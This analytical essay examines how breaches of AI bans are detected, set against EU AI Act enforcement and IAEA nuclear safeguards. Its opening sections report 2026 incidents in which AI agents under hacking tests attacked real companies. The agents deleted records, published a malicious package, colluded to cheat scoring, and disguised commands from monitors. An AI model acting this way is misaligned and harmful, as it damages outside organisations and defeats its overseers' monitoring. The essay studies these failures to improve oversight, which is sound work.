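Anthropic took much longer to detect its incidents. It began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and found three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. The January incident came to light in August, after at least six months. By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations affected by the first three incidents, and neither had detected anything.

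The three incidents did different amounts of damage. Claude Opus 4.7 obtained a company's credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September Anthropic added that the model had also deleted records. An internal research model broke into another company's application. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and it then entered a security company's infrastructure. The public repository's automatic filter removed the package after about an hour, but nobody connected it to an AI model under test.

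Anthropic has changed its account of what the models believed. In July it said that the models had attacked real systems because they thought these were part of the exercise, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. It now describes recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack. Clues that it was not allowed made it attack much less often. The internal research model eventually realized that its target was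 real and stopped, but in most replays it kept going.

The OpenAI case differs because the victim noticed first. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13, and Hugging Face had cut off their access by July 13. Hugging Face published a notice on July 16, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On July 19 an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems, which at first seemed unrelated to the Hugging Face intrusion. On July 20 staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI thus recognized the intrusion nine days after it began. By then, OpenAI reports, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials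 and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

These agents knew that Hugging Face was not part of the exercise. OpenAI published reasoning in which one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but continued because of the goal. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, reached a similar conclusion. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They recognized that it was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat the test's scoring. A few agents refused. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and worked within a scope that OpenAI had agreed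 to. There were so many transcripts that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

| Incident | Breach | Recognized by the organization running the model | Lag | Had anyone outside noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking test | July 25–28 | July 28 | About 3 days | A maintainer had rejected the malicious code |
| Anthropic, earliest incident in the first review | April | July 23–24 | 12 to 16 weeks | Neither of the two organizations reached by July 30 |
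| Anthropic, incident found later | January | August | 6 to 8 months | Not reported |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | 9 days | Hugging Face, by July 13 |

A ban on unauthorized intrusion would apply to all of these cases, whatever the models believed. Their beliefs matter more for preventing the next breach, because clearer information about what is real and what is permitted can restrain a model that has misjudged its situation, as it did with Opus 4.7. It would probably have done little to restrain agents that already knew they had gone beyond what was permitted.

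### Tests as the place of first occurrence

All of these breaches happened during tests of how well a model could hack, and a capability ban depends on tests of this kind. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Meta has disclosed a similar case, in which a testing error gave one of its models internet access and the model exploited a weakness at another company. If a government enforced a ban on hacking skill by testing for it, the tests would create opportunities for models to breach a ban on hacking behavior.

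Such tests are unusually likely to bring the behavior out. Testers switch off safeguards to see everything the model can do, and they reward persistence. Some of the tasks are also impossible. ExploitGym, the hacking test in use at the time of the incident, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before. OpenAI found that those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. At AISI, faulty prompts led agents in some runs to conclude that no permitted solution existed. This doesn't fully explain the behavior, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still went out of bounds.

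Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to describing this as AI going rogue. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. Her objection is fair as a comment on blame, since people chose the task and left the connection open. It is a weaker defense against a behavior ban, because the testers had directed the agents at practice targets, not strangers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo Research, points out that similar behavior has now appeared at several developers, all of which have strong commercial reasons to get rid of it.

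Careless testing looks worse given how many runs it takes to detect a rare behavior. If the behavior occurs with probability p per run, a tester who carries out 3/p runs should expect to see it about three times. If someone has left the test environment open by mistake, these would be three attacks on real organizations instead of three useful observations in a sealed environment.

Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to confirm that every task has a solution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also recommends phrasing limits as instructions rather than descriptions. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if someone misconfigures the network. If the prompt instead told the model it had no internet access, that would now be false, and the model would have a reason to treat real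 systems as fake.

### Signals that nobody recognized as a breach

OpenAI had several warnings before July 19. OpenAI's chronology lists them:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and getting forbidden access to the internet.
- On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to the hacking evaluation and to the agents' messages in the software store, but the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop.
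- On July 5, responders to the store's outage found that someone had administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt it and blocked the known route in. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

The detection lag was 55 days if it runs from the first forbidden internet access in May to the discovery on July 20 that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and 23 days if it starts at the June alert. Throughout that time, the company had evidence that agents were breaking its rules. The people who had seen the messages in May did not handle the July 5 outage, and the leaders of the response did not understand what the messages meant. They fixed a security flaw without realizing that the agents were working together and would look for another.

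OpenAI has been slightly inconsistent about how much it blames itself. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company conceded in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The summary it published the same day used "should" instead of "could".

The June decision is easier to understand given how many alarms are false. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one run in 1,000, and the real behavior occurs in one run in 23,501, as in Anthropic's first review. The monitor would raise about 23 false alarms for each real one, and staff who had dismissed the first 20 would be inclined to dismiss the next. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, the first pass flagged 9.2 million, far too many for people to read, so the company had Claude review them.

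Anthropic, by contrast, had recorded everything its models did but failed to read most of it. It says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. If an incident is confined to one run, a company that samples one transcript in ten at random has a 10% chance of picking that run. If the incident is spread over four runs, the chance of picking at least one of them is still only about a third.

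AISI did better largely because its staff acted on an ambiguous alert within minutes. They had no more reason than OpenAI's responders to think that unusual traffic meant an attack on strangers, but they opened the agent's records and stopped everything when they saw what was in them.

### Detecting the attempt

An agent reasons in text and proposes an action, such as running a command, which ordinary software then carries out. A live monitor, usually a second AI model or a set of rules, can read the reasoning and the proposed action before the software carries it out. Anthropic has built a monitor for its tests that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when an agent tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. A blocked attempt breaches a ban only if the ban covers attempts as well as completed intrusions, in which case the developer learns of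 the breach almost immediately and before any harm.

Monitors that alert people without blocking the action are slower. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring of a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) detects something concerning. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so about an hour could pass between detection and a pause. That would have been soon enough to limit the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from a single compromised server process to control across several clusters of machines. Mythos 5's malicious package ran on 15 systems in the roughly one hour it was online, so a pause after an hour would have come too late.

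The evidence that monitors would have worked comes from replaying old incidents. OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But the company had tuned that monitor to catch more of the behavior seen in the incident, so the replay is weak evidence of how well it would detect new kinds of behavior. A page would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they had let the run continue after the June 27 alert.

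In Anthropic's replays, its new blocking monitors caught the behavior reliably. The filters that normally check its Claude Fable 5 model for hacking would have blocked all three of the main incidents, and the checks on autonomous actions in its products would have blocked two. Anthropic reports that a monitor reviewing the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it, too, treated the model's claims about being in a simulation as true. A monitor like this also needs independent evidence to check the reasoning against, such as a record of which addresses the agent is contacting.

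The records may be unreliable. OpenAI says it saw agents try to falsify their records, but that none of these attempts affected the logs its monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had disguised what a command did. Every case it found was a small trial, and the disguises seemed aimed at the automatic scoring rather than human reviewers. METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler cases.

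If training penalizes a model every time a monitor flags it, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behavior. Anthropic says it modified the monitor it uses in training to avoid encouraging this.

In the summer of 2026, gaps in what was monitored did more damage than any weakness in the monitors. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the incident took place. AISI's security team caught its agents through general network monitoring. AISI says real-time monitoring of the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner, and it is now introducing such a system. "You just don't test without monitoring," Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American. He said the incidents had different causes but shared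 this failure.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. A developer can impose such a rule only on the computers it controls. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and anyone who downloads an open-source model can run it without a monitor.

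## Checking a use ban after the prohibited use

Inspectors checking a use ban usually have little to look for until someone has broken it. A system that reads faces or voices looks the same whether its owner plans to use it lawfully or unlawfully. *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, the main guide to the EU's AI bans from Denmark's Agency for Digital Government, explains that the bans concern specific situations in which someone uses an otherwise lawful system for a prohibited practice. An inspector therefore has to establish purpose and context, which no test of the model can show.

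The EU's ban on emotion recognition shows why a use ban can be hard to check before the prohibited use. According to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forbudt brug af AI*, the ban applies only in workplaces and educational institutions, and only to emotions inferred from biometric data such as a voice or a facial expression. Tiredness and pain do not count as emotions. An employer may therefore use a camera to detect that a driver is falling asleep, but not to infer that the driver is angry. An inspector who examined the software before anyone used it might find that it could do both.

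### How a breach comes to light

Victims can complain only if they know what happened. Someone who appears in a fake intimate image may find out as soon as it circulates. But if an agency secretly scores an applicant, the applicant may see only the rejection. ARTICLE 19 (2024), which campaigns for freedom of expression, reports that civil society groups from the UK to India have learned about deployments of face recognition and similar tools only afterwards or from newspapers.

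A regulator can open an inquiry without a complaint and ask for contracts, settings and logs, but it needs a reason to pick one organization out of thousands. A company that runs a model on its own servers can search its customers' accounts for forbidden requests. Its records begin with the first request, so it has the earliest evidence, but it can't see what customers do on other services or on their own computers. Incident reports add what the law requires organizations to disclose. Police and intelligence agencies matter most when the user is a criminal group or a foreign state, because these users will not respond to a regulator's inquiries.

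To prove a breach, an investigator has to show that someone used AI, who it was, and for what purpose. Few sources have all this information. A victim knows about the damage but may not know that AI was involved. A developer knows the account and the requests but may not know who is behind the account or what happened to the output. Hugging Face, for example, cut off its attackers in July 2026 and learned whose models they were about a week later.

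A new EU rule should make AI's involvement easier to prove. Since December 2, 2026, companies whose generative systems were on the EU market before August have had to mark the output as AI-generated in a machine-readable format (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A mark can show that a picture came from an AI system, but not who asked for it or whether the person in it consented. It will help little with break-ins, since an attacker has a strong reason to remove it.

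### Intrusions in the fall of 2026

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not novel. The lack of novelty makes AI's part harder to prove, because a familiar technique leaves much the same traces whether a person or a model carries it out.

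Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, a daily rate at least seven times that of the spring. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports a suspicion that many involved AI, but the number of breaches cannot confirm this. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The British and American warnings therefore came about two months or more after the activity began, although investigators may have known about it earlier.

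The British agency also found that attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold model access. Both get around account reviews, since people can use an open model without an account, and resold access leads an investigator to the original account holder instead of the attacker.

In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea within weeks, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). That was fast measured from the theft, but Binance's own investigation, which Futurism covered in November, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

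AI's role in the theft is less clear than who was responsible. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal pointed out that the hijacked tool was Binance's own and argued that the other steps needed no AI. A ban on using AI to break into computers might cover an attacker who takes over the victim's tool, but a ban on deploying AI for theft might not, because Binance had deployed the tool. If the tool ran on an outside company's model, that company would have seen requests from a legitimate customer. The FBI could name a culprit without resolving these questions because theft is a crime with or without AI, but a regulator enforcing an AI-specific ban would have had to resolve them.

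### What twenty jurisdictions have banned

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined how far written rules provide for detection. The twenty jurisdictions, which include the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and Brazil, have economic or regulatory weight but no frontier developer. Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites, using AI tools for much of the extraction. They recorded 127 prohibitions on general-purpose AI, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

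They sorted the prohibitions by target. Their "outcome" class covered bans on a specified harmful result, whatever the design or intent behind it. They had no class for behavior, so some of their capability bans would probably count as behavior bans if the classes were capability, behavior and use.

| Target of the prohibition | Number | Share in binding law | Share naming a way to detect a breach |
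|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 90 | About half | About half |
| Capability | 24 | About a fifth | About two-fifths |
| Outcome | 13 | – | – |

Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% don't specify any way to detect a breach. Among those that do, more than half rely on the regulated organization to monitor itself, and 30% don't name a monitor. Only 14%, or about eight prohibitions, name someone else, such as a certification body or the police.

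Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 name no detection mechanism, compared with about half of the other 88 bans. Schwab and colleagues explain that absolute bans tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, while conditional bans belong to administrative systems that already have supervisors. The figure for absolute bans partly reflects how lawyers draft, since a law against burglary doesn't explain how the police will find burglars either. Police still find some burglars, but burglary has a victim who notices, while a person whom an AI system has secretly scored may not.

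About 45 of the 90 use bans are binding, compared with about five of the 24 capability bans. Most of the capability bans are recommendations. None of the 127 prohibitions defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect, so a tester would have nothing to compare a worrying score with. On this evidence, governments that want early detection would first have to make their capability bans legally enforceable.

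The study covers what rules require, not what happens in practice. Schwab and colleagues left out the United States and China, anything on defense or national security, and general laws that don't address AI. These exclusions are why they found no prohibition on offensive hacking capability, even though hacking is widely illegal. They chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages don't represent the whole world. The EU, Brazil and Taiwan account for more than half of the use bans. The study also usually counted each section of a law as one record, so a country that spreads its bans over many short sections appears to have more of them.

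### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2, 2025, is the best-known set of use bans. Guides from Denmark's Digitaliseringsstyrelsen show that several of these bans depend on facts that exist only once someone has used the system. The agency lists data collected over a period and harmful treatment among the conditions for social scoring, and it reads the ban on exploiting vulnerable people as covering only systems that cause serious harm or risk causing it.

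| Banned practice | What a regulator has to establish |
|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation, or exploiting people's vulnerabilities | That the system changed someone's behavior, and that serious harm followed or was likely |
| Social scoring | That the score led to harmful treatment |
| Predicting crimes by profiling | That the prediction rested solely on the person's profile or characteristics |
| Building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping | Where the images came from |
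| Emotion recognition at work or in education | What the system inferred, and from what data |
| Sorting people by sensitive traits, such as political opinions, using biometric data | Which traits the system inferred |
| Real-time biometric identification in public by police | That no exemption applied |
| Sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person (from December 2, 2026) | That the person had not consented, and that the maker or user met further conditions |

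For manipulation, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen lists only harm that the system causes, but the act also covers harm that is reasonably likely. A regulator may therefore act before anyone suffers serious harm, though it still has to show that the manipulation works. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 5 give examples, such as websites that use AI to trick people into spending money. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers* reports that the guidelines are not legally binding.

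National authorities do most of the enforcement. Denmark was the first member state to pass the necessary law, on May 8, 2025, and divided the work among three authorities, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation*. The Agency for Digital Government handles manipulation, exploitation, social scoring, face scraping and emotion recognition. The data protection authority handles crime prediction and biometric sorting. The third authority is the court administration. A draft of the law before Denmark's parliament allowed inspectors to bring independent experts, call on the police for help and publish their decisions in Article 5 cases.

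By September 2026, the agency had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices, in telemarketing and other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The bans had taken effect nineteen months earlier, so even in the country that was quickest to legislate, a company that broke one on the first day could have gone that long without an inspection. Inspecting a chosen industry is still better than waiting for complaints, because it can uncover practices that the people affected don't know about.

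On August 2, 2026, the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to evaluate them, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit responsible for evaluation had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the act covers models that escape a testing environment. This first test of the EU's powers over models concerns hacking, which none of the outright bans in Article 5 mentions.

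These cases could take years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an October 2026 draft would give the EU's AI Office five years to impose a fine, and that any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a maximum of ten years. A long limitation period gives investigators time to deal with complicated evidence, but it doesn't speed up detection. A company could replace the offending model several times before the case ended.

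### When a use ban can act earlier

Schwab and colleagues write that authorities can enforce bans on uses and outcomes only after misconduct or harm has occurred. That is true of many use bans, but lawmakers can define the misconduct so that it comes early.

Several American cities have banned official use of face recognition, starting with San Francisco in 2019. ARTICLE 19 reports that some of these bans also forbid officials to request, obtain, possess or even evaluate the technology. A purchase leaves a contract and an invoice, so an auditor may find a breach before anyone has searched for a face. Donations can bypass public scrutiny, so some of the bans specify whether they cover gifts.

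Exemptions make bans on possession harder to check. Some cities allow face recognition in criminal investigations or searches for missing people. An auditor who finds the software in a police department must find out what officers were using it for, a step that a ban on possession was supposed to make unnecessary. These bans also work best when they apply to a few known organizations and a specialized tool. A city can forbid its police to own face recognition software, but a government could hardly forbid everyone to own a general-purpose model just because some people might use it for fraud.

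The EU's ban on scraping faces also covers a preparatory step. A company breaches the ban by building the database, possibly long before anyone uses the database to identify a stranger.

The newest Article 5 bans, on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, set separate conditions for makers and users. A user breaches them only by using the system for the purpose of making such material. A maker can breach them by putting the system on the market, even if they intended it for something else. Under the conditions Jarovsky quotes, the forbidden output must be a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical changes, and the system must lack adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it.

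A regulator could examine and test the maker's safeguards on the first day of sale to look for a breach by the maker. This resembles the check on a capability ban and can miss as much, but the maker is allowed to keep a capable model if its safeguards work. The bans took effect only on December 2, so regulators have no record yet of how this works in practice.

Checks on customers, such as OpenAI's extra vetting for GPT-6.2 Astra, can also come before the harm. Vetting establishes a customer's identity more reliably than their intent, and a vetted customer may still resell access. Schwab and colleagues report that Israel's anti-money-laundering authority instructs banks and similar firms to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes, including by a customer, raises suspicion. A bank that spots a fake face during an identity check could report it before any money moves.

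A developer that monitors requests can also interrupt a misuse in progress. If an intruder asks a hosted model for help over several days, the developer has several chances to refuse, close the account and warn the target. The months of preparation at Binance would have left plenty of time for this. But if Segal is right that most of the steps needed no AI, an AI developer would have seen few of them.

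How soon a use ban can be enforced depends largely on who runs the model. A hosted service can detect a prohibited use while it is happening if users' requests reveal their purpose. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, the first evidence of a prohibited use will often be the harm it causes.

### Incident reports and near misses

After harm occurs, someone has to report it to the authorities. A workable reporting duty must state who receives the report, what event triggers it, how soon it is due, and what happens to an organization that fails to file it. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that impose or recommend reporting of serious incidents in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Only three of these provisions, two in EU law and one in Brazil, set both a deadline and a consequence. The Brazilian rule gives courts 72 hours to report adverse events involving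 generative AI. Ten of the jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own.

Companies that provide the most capable models in the EU must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and can be fined if they don't, but they have no fixed deadline. Outside the EU, the study found no binding requirement in force for AI providers to report serious incidents.

Many reports arrive through channels that governments built for other purposes. India's computer emergency team requires reports of certain cyber incidents within six hours and has added AI-assisted exploitation to the list. Datatilsynet's *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026) explains that many data breach notifications led Denmark's data protection authority to look more closely at companies and public bodies that unintentionally process personal data through publicly available AI tools.

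However, reporting rules made for other purposes still apply only to the events they were written to cover. Even a serious AI incident may not have to be reported to anyone if it involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction.

Breaches of use bans are also hard to detect because the person who knows most about a breach is the one who committed it. An employer who secretly uses AI to read workers' emotions is unlikely to report it. The duties in the study require organizations to report only on what is under their own control, and no authority is responsible for combining the reports. If one group used five companies' models to commit a fraud, each company might see a minor incident and nobody would see the whole scheme.

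Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report a near miss, and they cite earlier work that found the same gap in California's SB 53. They could have missed a separate rule on near misses, though, because they set out to collect duties triggered by actual harm. They describe two exceptions, both voluntary. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a near miss matters only if the provider judges that it seriously undermines the case for the model's safety. South Korea's guidelines for financial companies are stricter and require a report if there is a concern that an AI incident may occur and spread through the financial system.

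The most useful near miss for a use ban would often be a forbidden request that a developer has blocked. If the developer has no duty to report the request, it can close the account and tell nobody. The same person can then try another company's model or download one that has no monitor.

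## How much warning early detection must give

Detection prevents harm only when it leaves enough time to act. Suppose a model acquires a banned skill on day 0 and someone could use it to do serious damage on day 30. A regulator that needs 10 days to choose and carry out a response can prevent the damage if a test reveals the skill on day 12, but not if the test reveals it on day 25.

The warning time is the time from breach to harm (H) minus the detection lag (L). In general, it must be longer than the time needed to decide and respond (R), so L + R < H.

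A breach that happens well before any harm can still leave a regulator too little time to act. If a developer breaches a capability ban a year before any harm, and the regulator takes eleven months to notice and two more to respond, the response comes a month too late.

### Inspections at fixed intervals

Take an inspector who visits every I days and never misses a breach. If the breach happens at a random moment, the wait until the next visit is equally likely to be any length from zero to I days. The inspector can act in time only if the wait is no longer than H − R days, and the chance of that is the share of the interval that H − R covers:

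chance of acting in time = (H − R)/I, kept between 0 and 1

With H = 30 and R = 10, the inspector has to find the breach within 20 days. Inspections every 90 days give a 20/90 chance of doing so, or about 22%. Inspections every 14 days make success certain, because the wait is never longer than 14 days.

The odds can also improve without more frequent inspections. If inspections stay 90 days apart, cutting R from 10 days to 5 raises the chance from 22% to 28%. Keeping R at 10 days but widening the gap between breach and harm by 30 days, for instance by banning an earlier step, raises it to 56%.

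For most use bans, H is close to zero because the harm starts with the prohibited use. H − R is then negative, and the chance of acting in time is zero however frequent the inspections. Inspections can still shorten a use that continues. If an employer illegally uses a camera to read workers' emotions, and R is 10 days, the practice lasts 55 days on average with inspections every 90 days and 17 days with inspections every 14 days. A use ban has a positive H only if it also covers an earlier step, as when a city forbids its police to buy face recognition software.

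The formula assumes that the breach comes at a random moment, but someone who knows the schedule can choose the moment. The best time to breach is just after a visit, because the wait for the next one is then the full I days. Iraq planned to do this in 1990. After it invaded Kuwait that August, it began a crash program to make a weapon from highly enriched uranium, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programs stay civilian, was monitoring the uranium. Iraq intended to divert it after the IAEA's routine inspection in November 1990 and turn it into weapon parts by April 1991, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. The Gulf War interrupted the plan.

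Unpredictable inspections take away this advantage. If inspections are equally likely on any day and average one every I days, the chance of at least one in the first H − R days after a breach is 1 − e^(−(H − R)/I), no matter when the breach happens. The table uses H = 30 and R = 10 again.

| Average time between inspections | Fixed schedule, breach at a random moment | Fixed schedule, breach just after a visit | Unpredictable visits |
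|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 22% | 0% | 20% |
| 30 days | 67% | 0% | 49% |
| 14 days | 100% | 100% | 76% |

When inspections are rare, only surprise inspections catch careful violators, and they catch careless ones almost as well as scheduled inspections do. When inspections are frequent enough for a fixed schedule to guarantee detection in time, the fixed schedule is better, because unpredictable visits sometimes leave a long gap. An inspectorate with enough resources would keep the fixed schedule and add surprise visits.

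### How nuclear safeguards set the interval

The IAEA has had to turn this reasoning into working rules. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), an essay written with James McKeon, explains that the agency's core verification task is to detect in good time if a state diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material usable in weapons.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a state to make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion. The figures allow for losses during manufacture.

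The time limit for detection depends on how close the material is to being usable in a weapon. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary estimates how long a state would need to convert each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb, and it recommends that the maximum detection time roughly match this conversion time. The agency derived three goals from these estimates: one month for material that a state can use in a weapon directly, three months for the same material inside used reactor fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or processing in a reactor.

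| Material | Estimated time to convert it into weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Either one inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

Every goal is at least as long as the longest estimate in its row, and the goal for metal is about three times as long. If a state diverted plutonium metal at a random moment and needed 10 days to shape it, monthly inspections would have a one-in-three chance of detecting the diversion before the state finished, even with no time set aside for a response.

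The estimates are deliberately pessimistic, which partly makes up for this. They assume that the state already has every secret facility it needs and has built and tested all the other parts of the bomb. They also leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the device. A less prepared state would take longer, and the IAEA accepts longer detection times where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities. Even so, the goals cover only detection, and the agency adds no time for governments to decide what to do.

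The agency does not assume that an inspection finds everything. When it plans how many items to measure, it uses a detection probability of 90% for "high" and 20% for "low". At 20%, the chance of success with inspections every 14 days in the earlier example would fall from 100% to about 27%, assuming that a miss on one visit does not make a miss on the next more likely. The agency also usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, so that inspectors do not have to investigate too many discrepancies.

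The IAEA's 2022 glossary describes a more flexible system. Inspectors now work out the plausible routes a particular state could take to a weapon and plan their visits around the steps along them. The glossary defines detection time as the estimated time available to detect a step, for example from the diversion to the end of the route. But the significant quantities and conversion times are the same as in 2001. A table of deadlines can stay in use for decades because nuclear physics has not changed.

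### Warning in the treaty record

The cases below show how much warning governments have had in practice, which rules about timing do not. They run roughly from the most warning to the least.

| Case | What the rule forbade | When outsiders could tell | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's plutonium | Keeping nuclear material undeclared | 1992, 14 years before the first test | North Korea refused inspections, froze its plutonium plants from 1994 to 2002, then expelled the inspectors |
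| Iraq's nuclear program | Seeking nuclear weapons | 1991, after a war and about ten years of secret work | Inspectors destroyed most of the known program by late 1992 |
| Soviet biological weapons | Developing or keeping them | Suspicion after a fatal leak in 1979, official admission in 1992 | Russia promised to end the program; the treaty still has no standing inspectorate |
| North Korea's first nuclear test, 2006 | Nuclear testing | The same day, with proof two weeks later | The UN Security Council condemned it; North Korea tested five more times by 2017 |
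| North Korea's sixth test, 2017 | Nuclear testing | At once from seismic signals; experts reviewed the data within two days | No radioactive trace ever confirmed it |
| Iraq's chemical attacks, 1980s | Using poison gas in war | After the attacks | Iraq continued until the war with Iran ended in 1988 |

North Korea had the longest interval between detection and the feared event. Soon after inspections began in 1992, the IAEA's analysis of nuclear waste did not match the amount of plutonium North Korea had declared, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). According to a United Nations account, American satellite images showed two more buildings of a kind used to store nuclear waste, which someone had tried to disguise by planting trees. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in February 1993, and North Korea refused it.

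The response was slower than the detection. The IAEA's board found North Korea in violation on April 1, 1993, and the Security Council called on it to comply 40 days later. The agreement that froze the plutonium plants came in October 1994, almost 19 months after the board's finding. In the meantime, North Korea hurriedly unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that prevented inspectors, who knew its declaration was wrong, from working out how much plutonium it had made.

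The warning did lead to the freeze, which lasted about eight years with inspectors permanently on site. However, the United States announced in October 2002 that North Korea had acknowledged a separate program to enrich uranium. When North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, other governments still had almost four years before its first nuclear test. They had enough time to act. Why governments so often fail to act on a breach they have detected is a question about deterrence.

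In Iraq, detection itself failed. A British minister told Parliament in November 1991 that regular inspections of Iraq's declared facilities had found no significant diversion, while Iraq was circumventing the safeguards elsewhere (Hansard, 1991). The press had speculated about secret work for years, but according to the IAEA's bulletin, no hard information was available, and national governments held what little there was. Davis and Kay (1992) estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the program employed roughly 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost $5–10 billion over ten years. They judged that one enrichment plant had brought Iraq within 18 to 30 months of having enough material for a bomb.

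Inspectors found all this because Iraq had lost a war it had started for other reasons, and the ceasefire let them search almost anywhere. Even then, Iraq buried equipment and moved it around in convoys. The inspectors had done most of their demolition work by November 1992, about 18 months after their first visit. Without a ceasefire to stop Iraq's work in the meantime, an inspection regime that took that long to respond would have had little or no time to spare.

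The inspectors also lengthened the time Iraq would need to build a nuclear device if it started again. By February 1994 they had removed all of its known weapon-usable material from the country. Removing the material seems to have mattered more than frequent visits. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a 1998 account from the Federation of American Scientists, warned that Iraq might in some circumstances build a device before anyone detected it, even under highly intrusive monitoring, because it lacked only the nuclear material. If Iraq had acquired the material abroad, H would have shrunk to the time needed for the last few steps.

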